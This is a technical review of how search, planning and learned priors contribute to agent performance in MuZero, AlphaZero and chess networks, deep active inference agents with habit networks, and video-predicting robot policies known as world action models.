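In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search in MuZero by removing them in different combinations. They tested the resulting agents on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the simulated control tasks Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%. Agents that did not use search to compute their learning targets still used the model to look one step ahead when computing them.

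| Search for learning targets | Search for acting in training | Search for acting at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

An agent that had used search throughout training lost about 10 points when it acted from its prior alone. Removing search from training as well lowered the score by another 44 points. Search helped the agents learn by giving the prior better targets to imitate and by leading the agents into more useful situations. These figures are medians across tasks, but there were exceptions. Search at test time made a large difference in Acrobot and Go.

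Limiting the search tree to a depth of two during training made little difference to the policy prior in most tasks, and gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. More search at test time did not reliably help. In a separate experiment on the seven tasks other than Go, the usual amount of search gained 7.4 percentage points over no search, but raising the budget to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual amount. Errors in the learned model may explain some of that loss, but giving the agents a perfect simulator and up to 625 simulations improved the median by only about 2 points.

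The most informative test of the prior's role replaced tree search with *breadth-first search*, which ignores the prior and expands every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of breadth-first search are enough to look at the result of each one. An agent that did this and took the highest-value action did substantially worse than one that followed its prior.

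Because the simulator made no mistakes, the problem must be the value function. It had learned from situations the agent usually encounters, and Hamrick and colleagues suggest that it is less reliable about actions the agent rarely takes. A planner that looks for the highest value will pick the actions whose values the function overestimates. Tree search mostly avoids them because the prior directs it elsewhere. On these tasks, search without the prior did worse than the prior alone, which limits how much of MuZero's choices can be credited to search.

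### A larger gain from planning

In 2023, He and colleagues found a larger benefit from planning. They trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and on the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the agents did substantially better when they searched before acting than when they sampled actions from their priors.

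The researchers then examined how much the learned model contributed. They compared the rewards it predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew over longer ones, even for the agent's own behaviour. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had supplied its training data.

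The errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. To measure this, He and colleagues used every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because searching the model for longer will not reveal a better way of acting if the model does not predict that it will succeed.

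A last set of experiments removed the value network from the search, so the results depended on the model's reward predictions. With equal priors for all actions, the search worked somewhat in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, it played better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true dynamics. In Breakout, it could not beat the prior.

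In MuZero, the prior therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions for which the learned model is accurate. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole and found smaller prediction errors in simulations guided by the learned prior than in simulations guided by equal priors. AlphaZero does not need this restriction, because the rules of chess are as accurate for bad moves as for good ones. But both agents rely on a value network, which can misjudge unfamiliar positions even when the model is perfect, as the breadth-first experiment showed.

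The two studies seem to disagree about how much planning matters at test time, but much of the difference comes from what they measured. Hamrick and colleagues compared final scores after long training and took the median over eight varied tasks. He and colleagues followed three other tasks throughout training, including early stages when the prior was still weaker than the search. They suggest that the earlier study's priors may have become close to optimal, leaving little for planning to add.

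That cannot be the entire explanation, since the gap in their own experiments lasted throughout training. The choice of tasks probably matters as well, because search was already crucial in some of the earlier study's tasks and almost useless in others. The value network contributes too. In Breakout, search beat the prior only when it could use the value network, so at least in that game, search did not help mainly because of the model's reward predictions. The two studies are compatible on the quality of the model, since neither found that a MuZero agent could depart far from its prior and plan its way to something much better.

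### Strength with and without search in Go and chess

Search has its largest effects in board games. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament that included earlier Go programs, a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, and a player that always chose the most probable move from AlphaGo Zero's network, without searching. For chess, Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without search. All the ratings use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of the time.

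| Program | Prior alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 5 seconds per move) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess, 400 simulations) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The Go and chess ratings come from separate tournaments, so they can be compared only within a row. AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search, rated within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European Go champion in 2015. With search, it was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo.

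Looking one move ahead accounts for part of the chess programs' improvement over their policy priors. When AlphaZero and Leela used only their value networks to compare the positions after each legal move, they reached ratings of 1,992 and 2,418, which were 215 and 126 points above their priors. The rest of the improvement came from the 400-simulation search.

These figures measure playing strength, not how often search changes the move. A program could follow its prior on most moves and still get most of its rating from search, because a single blunder can lose a game.

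Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the kind of position where search corrects a prior. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network favours the winning move in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually favoured a quieter move. In one example, it gave a move that forces mate in two a probability of 5.8%.

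The researchers then ran the same kind of search that had supplied the network's training targets. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. So the prior would have learned the correct moves if these positions had occurred in training. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions most likely never occurred there, and that the prior favored safe play because it works well in ordinary games.

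With enough simulations, the complete program also finds these solutions in play. It needs more simulations than it would if its prior came from the second-to-last layer, because the search first has to overcome the final layer's high ranking of a different move. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer reduces the number of simulations needed. In 97.0% of the puzzles that the network got wrong, its own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it ranked first, so comparing those two positions would have exposed the mistake.

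### How far chess can go without search

In the same tournament, Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network did about as well as Leela's prior and far better than AlphaZero's. Newer networks have improved on it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on self-play games from Leela, in which each move came from a search of 600 positions. The network treats each square of the board as a separate input and learns which squares are related in a given position.

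When this network plays its most probable move, its rating is 2374 ± 37, on a scale that holds the older network at 2299. It also needs less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation per move, because it evaluates the position once instead of scoring every legal move separately. If the new network instead compares the positions after each legal move, it reaches 2466, the highest rating in the comparison, but this again depends on looking one move ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network, using only its policy, won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

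*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives two reasons why imitating search is not quite the right training for a network that will play without it. First, the share of search visits each move receives is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that must commit without further checking. Second, the training games come from a stronger player that did search, so the network playing on its own reaches positions that those games seldom contain.

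Miłosz and colleagues continued training the Chessformer network by having it play against itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, their highest-rated version had gained about 17 (±8) Elo points, and its accuracy on chess puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.7%. They warn that the rating gain comes partly from picking the best of many configurations. Puzzle accuracy was a poor guide to playing strength. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them but lost 258 Elo points.

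For most of the new solutions, the original network had already ranked the winning move second or third. Training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. The tree search example showed much the same limitation. Self-play can reward only the moves that the policy tries, so a move with a very low probability is unlikely to be reinforced, whether or not the program searches.

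Full engines remain much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. Those ratings come from a different list from the 2374 rating, so the gap does not reliably measure how much search adds. Ratings can vary greatly between pools of opponents. The network of Ruoss and colleagues rated about 600 points higher against people than against programs. For this reason, Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, none of which has been tested at the slow time controls of classical chess.

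Search is still useful with better networks, and these networks also strengthen programs that search. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with their own network of similar size, the engine gained more than 100 Elo points at each of the three time controls they tested.

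## When does a deep active inference agent plan, and when does its habit network choose?

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce one quantity, free energy. Deep active inference applies the theory to agents made of neural networks. One of its best-known agents, from 2020, combines a tree search with a policy network, as AlphaZero does. The policy network, called the *habit network*, learns to copy the actions the search selects.

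The deep active inference agent searches before every action, in familiar situations as well as new ones, and its habit network only helps to direct the search. Other active inference agents act from a single pass through a network, with mixed results.

### Free energy and expected free energy

An active inference agent has a *generative model*, which gives probabilities for the hidden states of the world, for how actions change those states, and for the observations they produce. It therefore includes what this report calls a world model. The agent cannot observe a state s directly, so it forms a belief q(s) about it. In the form given by Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, perception adjusts this belief to reduce the *variational free energy*

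F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[log p(o | s)]

The first term measures how far the belief differs from what the model predicted before the observation o arrived. The second measures how well the believed state accounts for o. F is never smaller than the surprise, −log p(o), so an agent that reduces F lowers an upper limit on its surprise. Dreamer trains its world model on much the same two terms.

Variational free energy concerns observations that the agent has already made. To choose actions, the agent uses *expected free energy*, written G, which it computes from observations that its model predicts for a given action sequence. (Active inference papers usually call such a sequence a "policy".) Lower values are better, and G has three parts:

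- *Preferred outcomes.* The agent has a distribution P(o) that gives high probability to the observations it should seek, and −log P(o) is the cost of each observation. A designer can build a reward into the agent by making rewarding observations more probable under P.
- *Information about states.* G falls by the amount that the predicted observations would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state.
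- *Information about parameters.* G also falls by the amount that they would reduce uncertainty about the model's own parameters, which encourages the agent to try things it cannot yet predict.

The agent then selects each sequence with a probability proportional to exp(−G).

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is in the hall and its dock is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Its preferences give 0.9 to being docked and 0.1 to not being docked. The robot can drive through the left door, move to a spot from which it can see into both rooms, or stay where it is. If it has nothing to learn about its parameters, the results in nats are:

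| Option | Cost from preferences | Information about states | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the left door | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.67 |
| Look into both rooms | 2.303 | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0.22 |
| Stay | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 0.11 |

Driving left docks the robot half the time, so its penalty is the average of −log 0.9 and −log 0.1. Either driving left or looking reveals which room holds the dock, and that information is worth log 2, or 0.693. Without the information term, looking would score no better than staying.

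Scoring three options is easy, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as it does for any exhaustive planner. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes this growth as arguably the major bottleneck in scaling up active inference. Scoring each sequence also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to estimate two kinds of uncertainty as well as the preferred outcomes.

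### How the planner uses the habit network

*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) combines tree search with amortization to reduce the computation planning requires. Its agent has a habit network, an encoder, a decoder and a transition network, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

The agent searches from its current latent state much as MuZero does, but it judges actions by G. In states the search has already explored, the agent draws actions at random, favouring those with high scores, whereas MuZero always takes the highest-scoring action. In states new to the search, the agent draws actions from the habit network's probabilities. After many simulations, it computes P(a), the share of visits each action at the root received, and draws the action it actually takes from P(a).

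Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, who examined the agent's code as well as the paper, write the score as

U(s, a) = −G(s, a) + c · Q(a | s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here G is the action's average expected free energy so far, N is its number of visits, and Q is the probability the habit network gives the action. This exploration bonus never grows, whereas AlphaZero's grows for an untried move while the program visits other moves. Fountas and colleagues set c to 1, so the habit network can add at most 1 to an action's score.

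The habit network has only a weak influence in states the search has already explored. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and each of three other actions 0.1, and all four have the same G. If the program draws actions in proportion to exp(U), it picks "right" 38% of the time at first. After ten visits to "right" and none to the others, this falls to 24%, slightly less than an even share. The network has much more influence in new states, where it supplies the action directly and the simulated robot would turn right 70% of the time. The planner therefore evaluates a first action partly on the assumption that the agent will follow its habits afterwards.

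The habit network learns from the planner in turn. Training takes the last state and adjusts the network to reproduce the action that the agent executed there, which the agent had drawn from P(a). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the planner's,

D = D_KL[Q(a) ‖ P(a)]

which reaches zero only when the two agree completely. At that point the network could replace the search in the situations it has learned, at the cost of a single pass.

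The full agent never replaces planning with the habit network's choice. In a review that NeurIPS published with the 2020 paper, one reviewer called the network's name misleading because it "never actually selects actions" and only initialises parts of the plan. The objection is correct for the full agent, but Fountas and colleagues also ran versions in which the habit network did choose actions.

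### The stopping rule

The researchers tested their agent in two environments. In the first, *object sorting*, the agent sees a square, an ellipse or a heart and can move it up, down, left or right. When the object crosses the bottom edge, the agent receives a reward that depends on the object's shape and where it crosses. The second is a task from Animal-AI, a three-dimensional environment. The agent can move forward or turn left or right, and it should approach green objects and avoid red ones.

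In both, the search stops early if one action is clearly ahead, which Fountas and colleagues define as

max P(a) − 1/|A| > T_dec

|A| is the number of actions, so 1/|A| is the share of visits each action would get if the search did not favour any of them. T_dec is a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise the search continues up to a fixed number of loops. Read literally, the rule would end most searches after a single loop, when one action has received every visit, so the program presumably tries the alternatives first.

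In object sorting, the agent performed best with a threshold of about 0.8. But with four actions, the left side of the rule cannot exceed 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, even if every visit goes to the same action. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent therefore never stopped planning early, however familiar the situation, and used all 300 permitted loops before each action. The reported optimum is approximate, but even a threshold of 0.7 would require more than 95% of the visits to go to one action.

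The result was different in Animal-AI, where the agent did best with a limit of 16 loops and a threshold of about 0.1. An action meets that threshold once it has more than 43% of the visits, so seven visits out of 16 are enough, and the rule could end a search early. The agent then draws its action from the visits made so far, so planning is shorter but the habit network still doesn't choose the action.

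Another test in Animal-AI blanked the agent's visual input at random moments, so the agent had to rely on its model's predictions. Performance fell as the blackouts grew longer, but it held up through longer blackouts when the threshold was lower. This may be because extra planning from an outdated estimate of the state adds little, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

### The habit network also changes the world model

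The divergence D between habit and planner has a second effect, on the transition network. The variance of each predicted state is σ²/ω, where σ² comes from the network and ω is a *precision* factor. In the published version of the paper, Fountas and colleagues define it as

ω_t = α / (1 + exp(−(b − D_{t−1}) / c)) + d

where α, b, c and d are constants. With their values for Animal-AI, ω is close to 7 when habit and planner agree, 6 when D is 0.5, and close to 5 when D is 1 or more. A large disagreement therefore makes the variance of the model's forecast about 40% larger.

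The rationale is that a large D means the agent has not yet formed a habit, so it probably knows little about the situation and should spend less effort learning its details. An agent could also use D to decide when to plan, but this one plans whatever the value of D.

When the world model predicts a broad range of states, part of that range may exist only because the habit network has not yet learned to match the planner. An engineer reading the world model might mistake the whole range for the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

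But varying ω may make the latent state easier to interpret. Fountas and colleagues found that agents with a varying ω learned latent dimensions that were more independent of one another than those of an agent with a fixed ω. In the object-sorting agent, one of the ten dimensions encoded the object's shape.

### Planner against habit

For object sorting, Fountas and colleagues compared full tree search with one-step lookahead and with the habit network alone. They plot the rewards as learning curves but don't give figures for the differences. Producing the curves took 10 hours per agent for the one-step and habit versions and about four days with full search.

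The Animal-AI agent is a less clear example of habits learned from planning. To save computation, the researchers trained it on data from a simple rule of moving towards the greenest pixels. This took nine hours, compared with eight days for training on the agent's own behaviour. If the habit network learned from the executed actions in the rule's data, it learned the rule rather than the planner's choices.

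These tests also do not establish that expected free energy is a better objective than reward. In a comparison limited to one-step predictions, object-sorting agents with the information terms explored more than an agent without them but collected about the same reward. On Animal-AI, Fountas and colleagues found that their agent did considerably better than two standard model-free methods, DQN and A2C, and about as well as a third, PPO2, with less variation between runs. All three baselines used default settings, and the researchers caution against treating the comparison as a thorough benchmark.

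### Agents at either end

Other active inference agents either have no habit network and always plan, or do not search at all. Champion and colleagues review several of them. An agent by Çatal and colleagues (2020) first trains its world model on a fixed dataset, then plans every action by comparing the expected free energy of rollouts.

At the other end is Beren Millidge's agent, from *Deep active inference as variational policy gradients* (2020). It has a transition network, a policy network and a critic that estimates the expected free energy of each action in one pass. The critic's training target, as Champion and colleagues reconstruct it, is

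G(s_t, a_t) = −r_t + intrinsic value + G(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

The last term is the critic's own estimate for the next step. The policy network then learns to match the action probabilities that the critic's estimates imply. The agent solved CartPole, the pole-balancing task.

The world model plays a much smaller part here than in Dreamer. In Millidge's code, the intrinsic value is the squared difference between the observation that followed an action and the one the transition network predicted. The model therefore supplies a prediction error for each real step in training, and the agent never learns from imagined rollouts. The agent also doesn't need a prediction to choose an action.

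An earlier agent by Kai Ueltzhöffer (2018) also acts from a policy network, but it does not use expected free energy. Training minimises the total variational free energy over an episode, with the target position written directly into one dimension of the latent state. This worked for driving a car up a hill to a known position. Champion and colleagues point out that a goal would be hard to specify this way for a game such as Pac-Man, where the agent must eat every dot while avoiding the ghosts.

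### What happened when researchers rebuilt the agents

Champion and colleagues describe the agent of Fountas and colleagues as the most ambitious and complete in the field. They confirmed that it solves object sorting but struggled to reproduce its training on Animal-AI. To find out which parts of such an agent matter, they built their own version one component at a time and tested each stage on object sorting for 500,000 training iterations. None of their agents used tree search. The earliest agents acted at random, and later ones chose actions using a critic's estimates or a policy network trained to match those estimates.

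| Agent | How it chooses | Object sorting | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model only | at random | fails | predicts well |
| With critic for reward | critic | solves it | predicts poorly |
| With critic for expected free energy | critic | fails | confident only about "down" |
| With policy network, for reward | policy network | no better than random | predicts fairly well |

The critics' results come from versions that usually took the action with the best estimate. When the agents instead sampled actions in proportion to exponentiated scores, even the reward critic failed. A standard DQN agent, which has no world model, also solved the task and collected more reward than any agent with a critic.

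The agent that minimised expected free energy chose "down" almost every time. Moving down brings the object across the bottom edge at a position unrelated to its shape, which earns zero on average. The agent became very good at predicting the result of this action but gathered too little data about the others.

This is the opposite of what the information term should do, and the way Champion and colleagues estimated it helps explain why. In theory, an action that brings information has a lower G. Their estimate instead adds to G the divergence between the transition network's forecast and the encoder's belief after the real observation. A divergence cannot be negative, so an observation the agent failed to predict can only raise G. This favours repeating an action whose result the agent already knows.

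Champion and colleagues tried three other versions of the information term, and none solved the task. One has the sign the theory calls for, since it lowers G when the belief is more certain than the forecast, but its training broke down numerically in at least one setup. In another experiment, they trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations, then added a fraction of the original information term. Even 1% of it sharply reduced the reward. They conclude that how to formulate this term in deep active inference is still an open question.

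Adding a policy network did not help. Champion and colleagues trained 15 such agents, covering five definitions of G and three ways of selecting actions, and most crashed from numerical instability. The one that did not crash was trained to maximise reward and did no better than chance. Its policy network and critic had learned similar internal representations, which suggests that the copying worked. The researchers suspect the sampling method caused the poor performance, because when the critic's estimates are close together, sampling from them is nearly the same as acting at random.

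These failures do not show that an active inference agent needs search. Fountas and colleagues' agent searches, but it also estimates the information terms differently, by sampling observations that its model predicts. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences. Champion and colleagues also ran all their tests in one simple environment.

In their experiments, the accuracy of an agent's world model was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. The agent with the best model acted at random, which gave it varied data to learn from. The agent that solved the task had a poor model, probably because it kept to the actions that earned reward. Its inaccurate forecasts did not stop it from acting well, because its critic chose each action without a rollout.

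### Later agents

Several later papers try to improve planning or reduce the computation it needs, rather than develop a habit network that could replace it. Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2024), in *Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines*, adapted the agent of Fountas and colleagues to decide how many machines in a factory workstation to keep running. The effects of a decision can take a long time to appear, and the reward may cover a few thousand steps, so a search based on immediate predictions suits the task poorly. They changed the agent's transitions and planning horizon to reduce the need for complex planning.

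*AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that learns simple video games in minutes and plans at every step. Like PlaNet, the agent samples action sequences and scores them in its world model, but the score includes information gain as well as reward. It keeps a moving average of the action probabilities, so each round of planning starts from the results of earlier ones. This saves some computation because the agent doesn't repeat the search several times before each action. Unlike a habit network, however, the average does not take the current state as an input.

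*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) addresses a weakness in scoring fixed action sequences. In the example of the robot in the hall, looking into both rooms was scored only for the information it would provide. A fixed sequence cannot use that information because it specifies the next door before the robot has looked, whereas a rule such as "look, then take the door that leads to the dock" can. The paper's method evaluates such rules, and it performed perfectly in a maze designed to test the difference, outperforming methods that score fixed sequences. Such a rule is a policy in the sense used for Dreamer and AlphaZero, but here the agent infers it by planning. The paper lists amortized inference among the tools that could extend the method to more complex environments.

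## Do robot policies need to predict the future while they act?

Many recent robot policies learn mostly by copying human demonstrations, whereas the agents described so far learn from rewards, a designer's preferences or their own searches. Some researchers build these policies out of networks that generate video. A *world action model* is a robot policy that learns to predict future video together with its own actions. Some of these policies generate a short video of what comes next whenever they choose their actions, while others predict video only during training.

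In conditions like those of training, robots perform almost as well without generating a video of the future. When the scene or the task changes, robots that process the future in some form do much better than those that don't, but they don't seem to need a finished video.

### Generating the future, or only learning from it

The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists four ways for a policy to use video prediction. The policy can generate a video of the future and derive its actions from it, generate video and actions together, take a video model's internal features as input, or use video prediction only as an extra training task.

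*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these designs, built from the same parts. Its robot policy joins a 5-billion-parameter video generator to a 1-billion-parameter action network. The policy takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns a chunk of 32 actions. In training, it also learns to predict a nine-frame video that covers the same chunk.

Both networks learn by *flow matching*. Training takes a real example y, either the frames or the actions of a demonstration, and mixes it with random noise ε:

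y_τ = (1 − τ) y + τ ε

At τ = 0 the example is clean, and at τ = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − y, the direction from the clean example y to the noise ε. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and moves the other way in small steps until it reaches a clean result. Fast-WAM uses 10 steps. Each step of video generation takes a pass through the larger network, so generating the video takes far more computation than any other part of a decision.

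The *joint* version denoises video and actions together, and the action network can read the partly denoised video at every step. The *video-first* version completes the video, then infers the actions that would produce it. Fast-WAM itself blocks the action network from reading future frames, even in training. When it acts, it omits those frames and runs the video network once, on the current image. The video network then supplies a latent state, roughly as the encoder does in Dreamer.

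### Imitation, with or without a video

Dreamer uses predicted futures to find actions that earn more reward. World action models are mostly trained without a reward. They learn to reproduce a human operator's actions and to predict what the camera recorded next.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, works out what follows from this. Let h be everything the robot has observed, y the future and a the action. A policy that imagines a future and then picks the action that goes with it chooses a with probability

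∫ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) dy = p(a | h).

The right-hand side is the target of a policy that copies the demonstrators directly, without imagining the future. Suppose the demonstrators picked up a cup with the left arm 70% of the time. A perfect world action model imagines a left-arm grasp 70% of the time and performs whichever grasp it imagined, so it uses the left arm as often as a perfect imitator. This result holds for ideal learners with unlimited data. Real learners may still benefit from video, because it can help them learn more from few demonstrations.

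Yu contrasts both kinds of imitator with a policy that predicts and compares the outcomes of candidate actions, as MuZero's search does. A world action model instead generates video of what will probably happen next, given how demonstrators behave. The video therefore combines the consequences of actions with the choice among them, which Dreamer keeps separate.

Some world action models learn by reinforcement as well as imitation. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from a pretrained model and improved its action network by reinforcement learning inside a second, frozen world model. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 43.4% to 75.1%.

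### Fast-WAM and the reply to it

Yuan and colleagues tested their policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms.

| Version | Future video when acting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | none | 91.8% |
| Joint | generated with the actions | 90.6% |
| Video-first | generated before the actions | 91.3% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | none | 83.8% |

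Fast-WAM is trained to predict video but does not generate a future while it acts. It did at least as well as the versions that generated one, and removing video prediction from training lowered its score by 8 points. It takes 190 milliseconds per decision, less than a quarter of the time existing video-generating models need. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

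Half of the RoboTwin trials take place in scenes with randomized backgrounds, clutter and lighting. However, the test did not show how well policies handle such scenes without training on them, because 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations also came from randomized scenes. The benchmark's official leaderboard allows only 50 demonstrations per task, all from clean scenes. In the version that Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *GreenWAM*, Fast-WAM succeeds in 77.8% of clean trials and 1.9% of randomized ones.

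In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026), Zhou, Ni and colleagues tested the same question under less familiar conditions. Using Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings, they compared an *explicit* model, which generates the future along with its actions, with a *latent* one, which does not generate the future. The two differ only in whether the action network can read the future frames. The tests use LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four groups of tasks.

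| Test | Explicit | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Held-out tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Held-out tasks, known only from video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

On familiar tasks the two models are less than a point apart, which agrees with Fast-WAM's result. They differ most in the last row, which covers tasks that were withheld from action training and shown to the models only in videos, without the robot's commands. Both video networks could learn from these videos what the tasks look like. The explicit model's action network had learned to turn predicted movements into commands, so it could do the same with new movements. The latent model's action network never receives a predicted movement, and the extra videos raised that model's success rate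 by less than 4 points.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two other matched pairs of policies. Letting the action network read the generated future raised success by 16.14 and 14.93 points in changed scenes, but lowered it by 2.33 and 4.00 points on a familiar benchmark. Training on video raised success from 77.96% to 81.22% in changed scenes, but a policy trained on actions alone did best on the familiar benchmark.

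### A future made of noise

Zhou and colleagues then asked how much of the future the explicit model has to generate. Without retraining the model or changing anything else, they ran its video network for only the first few of the 10 steps, after which the action network kept reading the same features.

One pass was enough, even though the future frames are still pure noise at that point and the program has not yet produced any picture of what comes next. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, this single pass beat the latent model by 8.2 to 89.8 points, depending on the test. The other nine passes, which turn the noise into a video, added at most 1.8 points and made the results worse in one of the four tests.

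The noise carries no information about the scene, so the benefit must come from what the video network computes when it receives noisy future frames next to a clean current one, as it did throughout its earlier training. Zhou and colleagues checked this by training models with other placeholders in the future positions. Success on held-out tasks known from video was 97.2% with noise, 9.8% with zeros, and 10.6% with learned placeholders.

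They built *Simple-WAM* on this finding. It makes one pass over a noise-filled future and uses the resulting features for the whole chunk of actions. In half of its training examples the future is pure noise, as it is when the model acts, and in the rest the noise level varies as usual. A decision takes 74.7 milliseconds, compared with 286.9 for the explicit model and 62.0 for the latent one. Under changed conditions, Simple-WAM succeeds in 79.5% of trials, compared with 67.7% for the explicit model. The researchers suggest this is because a changed camera or background can spoil a generated video, and Simple-WAM doesn't generate one.

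On a real two-armed robot, the three models scored within 2.3 points of one another on familiar tasks. On a new task known only from video, Simple-WAM succeeded in 87.8% of trials, the explicit model in 68.9% and the latent one in 10.0%. All of these models use a 5-billion-parameter video network without large-scale pretraining on robot data. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold for larger models or with such pretraining.

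### When one pass is not enough

Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found that policies that act without predicting the future can fail in unfamiliar places. They trained policies on DROID, which contains 95,000 robot demonstrations from 564 real scenes, and tested them in places the robot had never been. In simulation, a video-first policy succeeded in 96.7% of trials and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. A policy that made one pass over random noise, much like Simple-WAM, succeeded in less than 3%, although the same method had matched the video-first policy on a variant of LIBERO.

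The mathematics of flow matching suggests a reason. The network's target is ε − y. When its input is pure noise, it knows ε exactly but can only guess y from the current scene c, so its best prediction is

v(ε, c) = ε − E[y | c].

Subtracting this from the noise gives E[y | c], the average of all the futures that might follow. If a robot is equally likely to reach for a cup with its left arm (y = −1) or its right (y = 1), the average is 0, a future that no demonstration contains. Running all the steps would produce one of the two actual futures, since every positive noise value ends at 1 and every negative one at −1, but the first step gives the same estimate for all of them. The action network reads features from inside the video network rather than this final output, so it may have more information than the average provides.

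An average does little harm if the demonstrations mostly agree. Kapoor and colleagues generated futures from random noise and compared them with the demonstrated ones. The squared error was more than ten times larger on DROID than on LIBERO.

A second problem was that even a policy trained on fully generated videos fitted the DROID demonstrations poorly. A video generated from random noise may show the robot using its left arm when the demonstrator used the right, so the action network has to learn commands that do not match the video it is given.

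iWAM deals with both problems by training the video network to jump between noise and a finished future in one pass, in either direction. For each demonstration, the network first maps the real future back to the noise that would have produced it. A second pass starts from that noise, and the action network learns from the features of this pass, which now correspond to the right future. When the robot acts, the program draws random noise and makes one pass, without producing a video.

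iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials. A faster version reached 91.7% with about a sixth of the video-first policy's latency. On a physical robot, this faster version succeeded in 85.0% of trials, the video-first policy in 80.0% and Fast-WAM in 13.3%. With 60 trials for each policy, the gap between the top two amounts to three trials.

*Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) also replaces video generation with a single pass through an encoder trained to predict features of the future. The method controls a robot at up to 11 decisions per second, even with a video network of 14 billion parameters.

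### What the predicted video reveals

A video of the robot's expected future is easy to inspect, but the robot's actions may not depend on the finished video if a noisy future works as well as a clear one. Fast-WAM, Simple-WAM and iWAM don't produce a finished video when they act. An engineer could let Simple-WAM finish its video for an observer, but the video would show one sampled future, and the robot might have acted on features that didn't yet specify a particular future. There is a stronger case for doing this with iWAM, because its training ties each noise sample to a particular future and the actions that go with it.

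Even when a robot generates a video, its actions may depend on only some aspects of it. Tang and colleagues tested this by altering the generated future while keeping everything else fixed. When they mixed it half and half with noise, the predicted actions changed by less than 1%. When they swapped the order of its two time slots, the actions changed by about 13% to 14% in changed scenes, and success fell by 24% to 32%. They conclude that the order of events in the generated future matters much more to the action than its exact content. However, the noise left half of the content in place, and a future that runs backwards is unlike anything in training, so part of the second effect may reflect the unfamiliar input.

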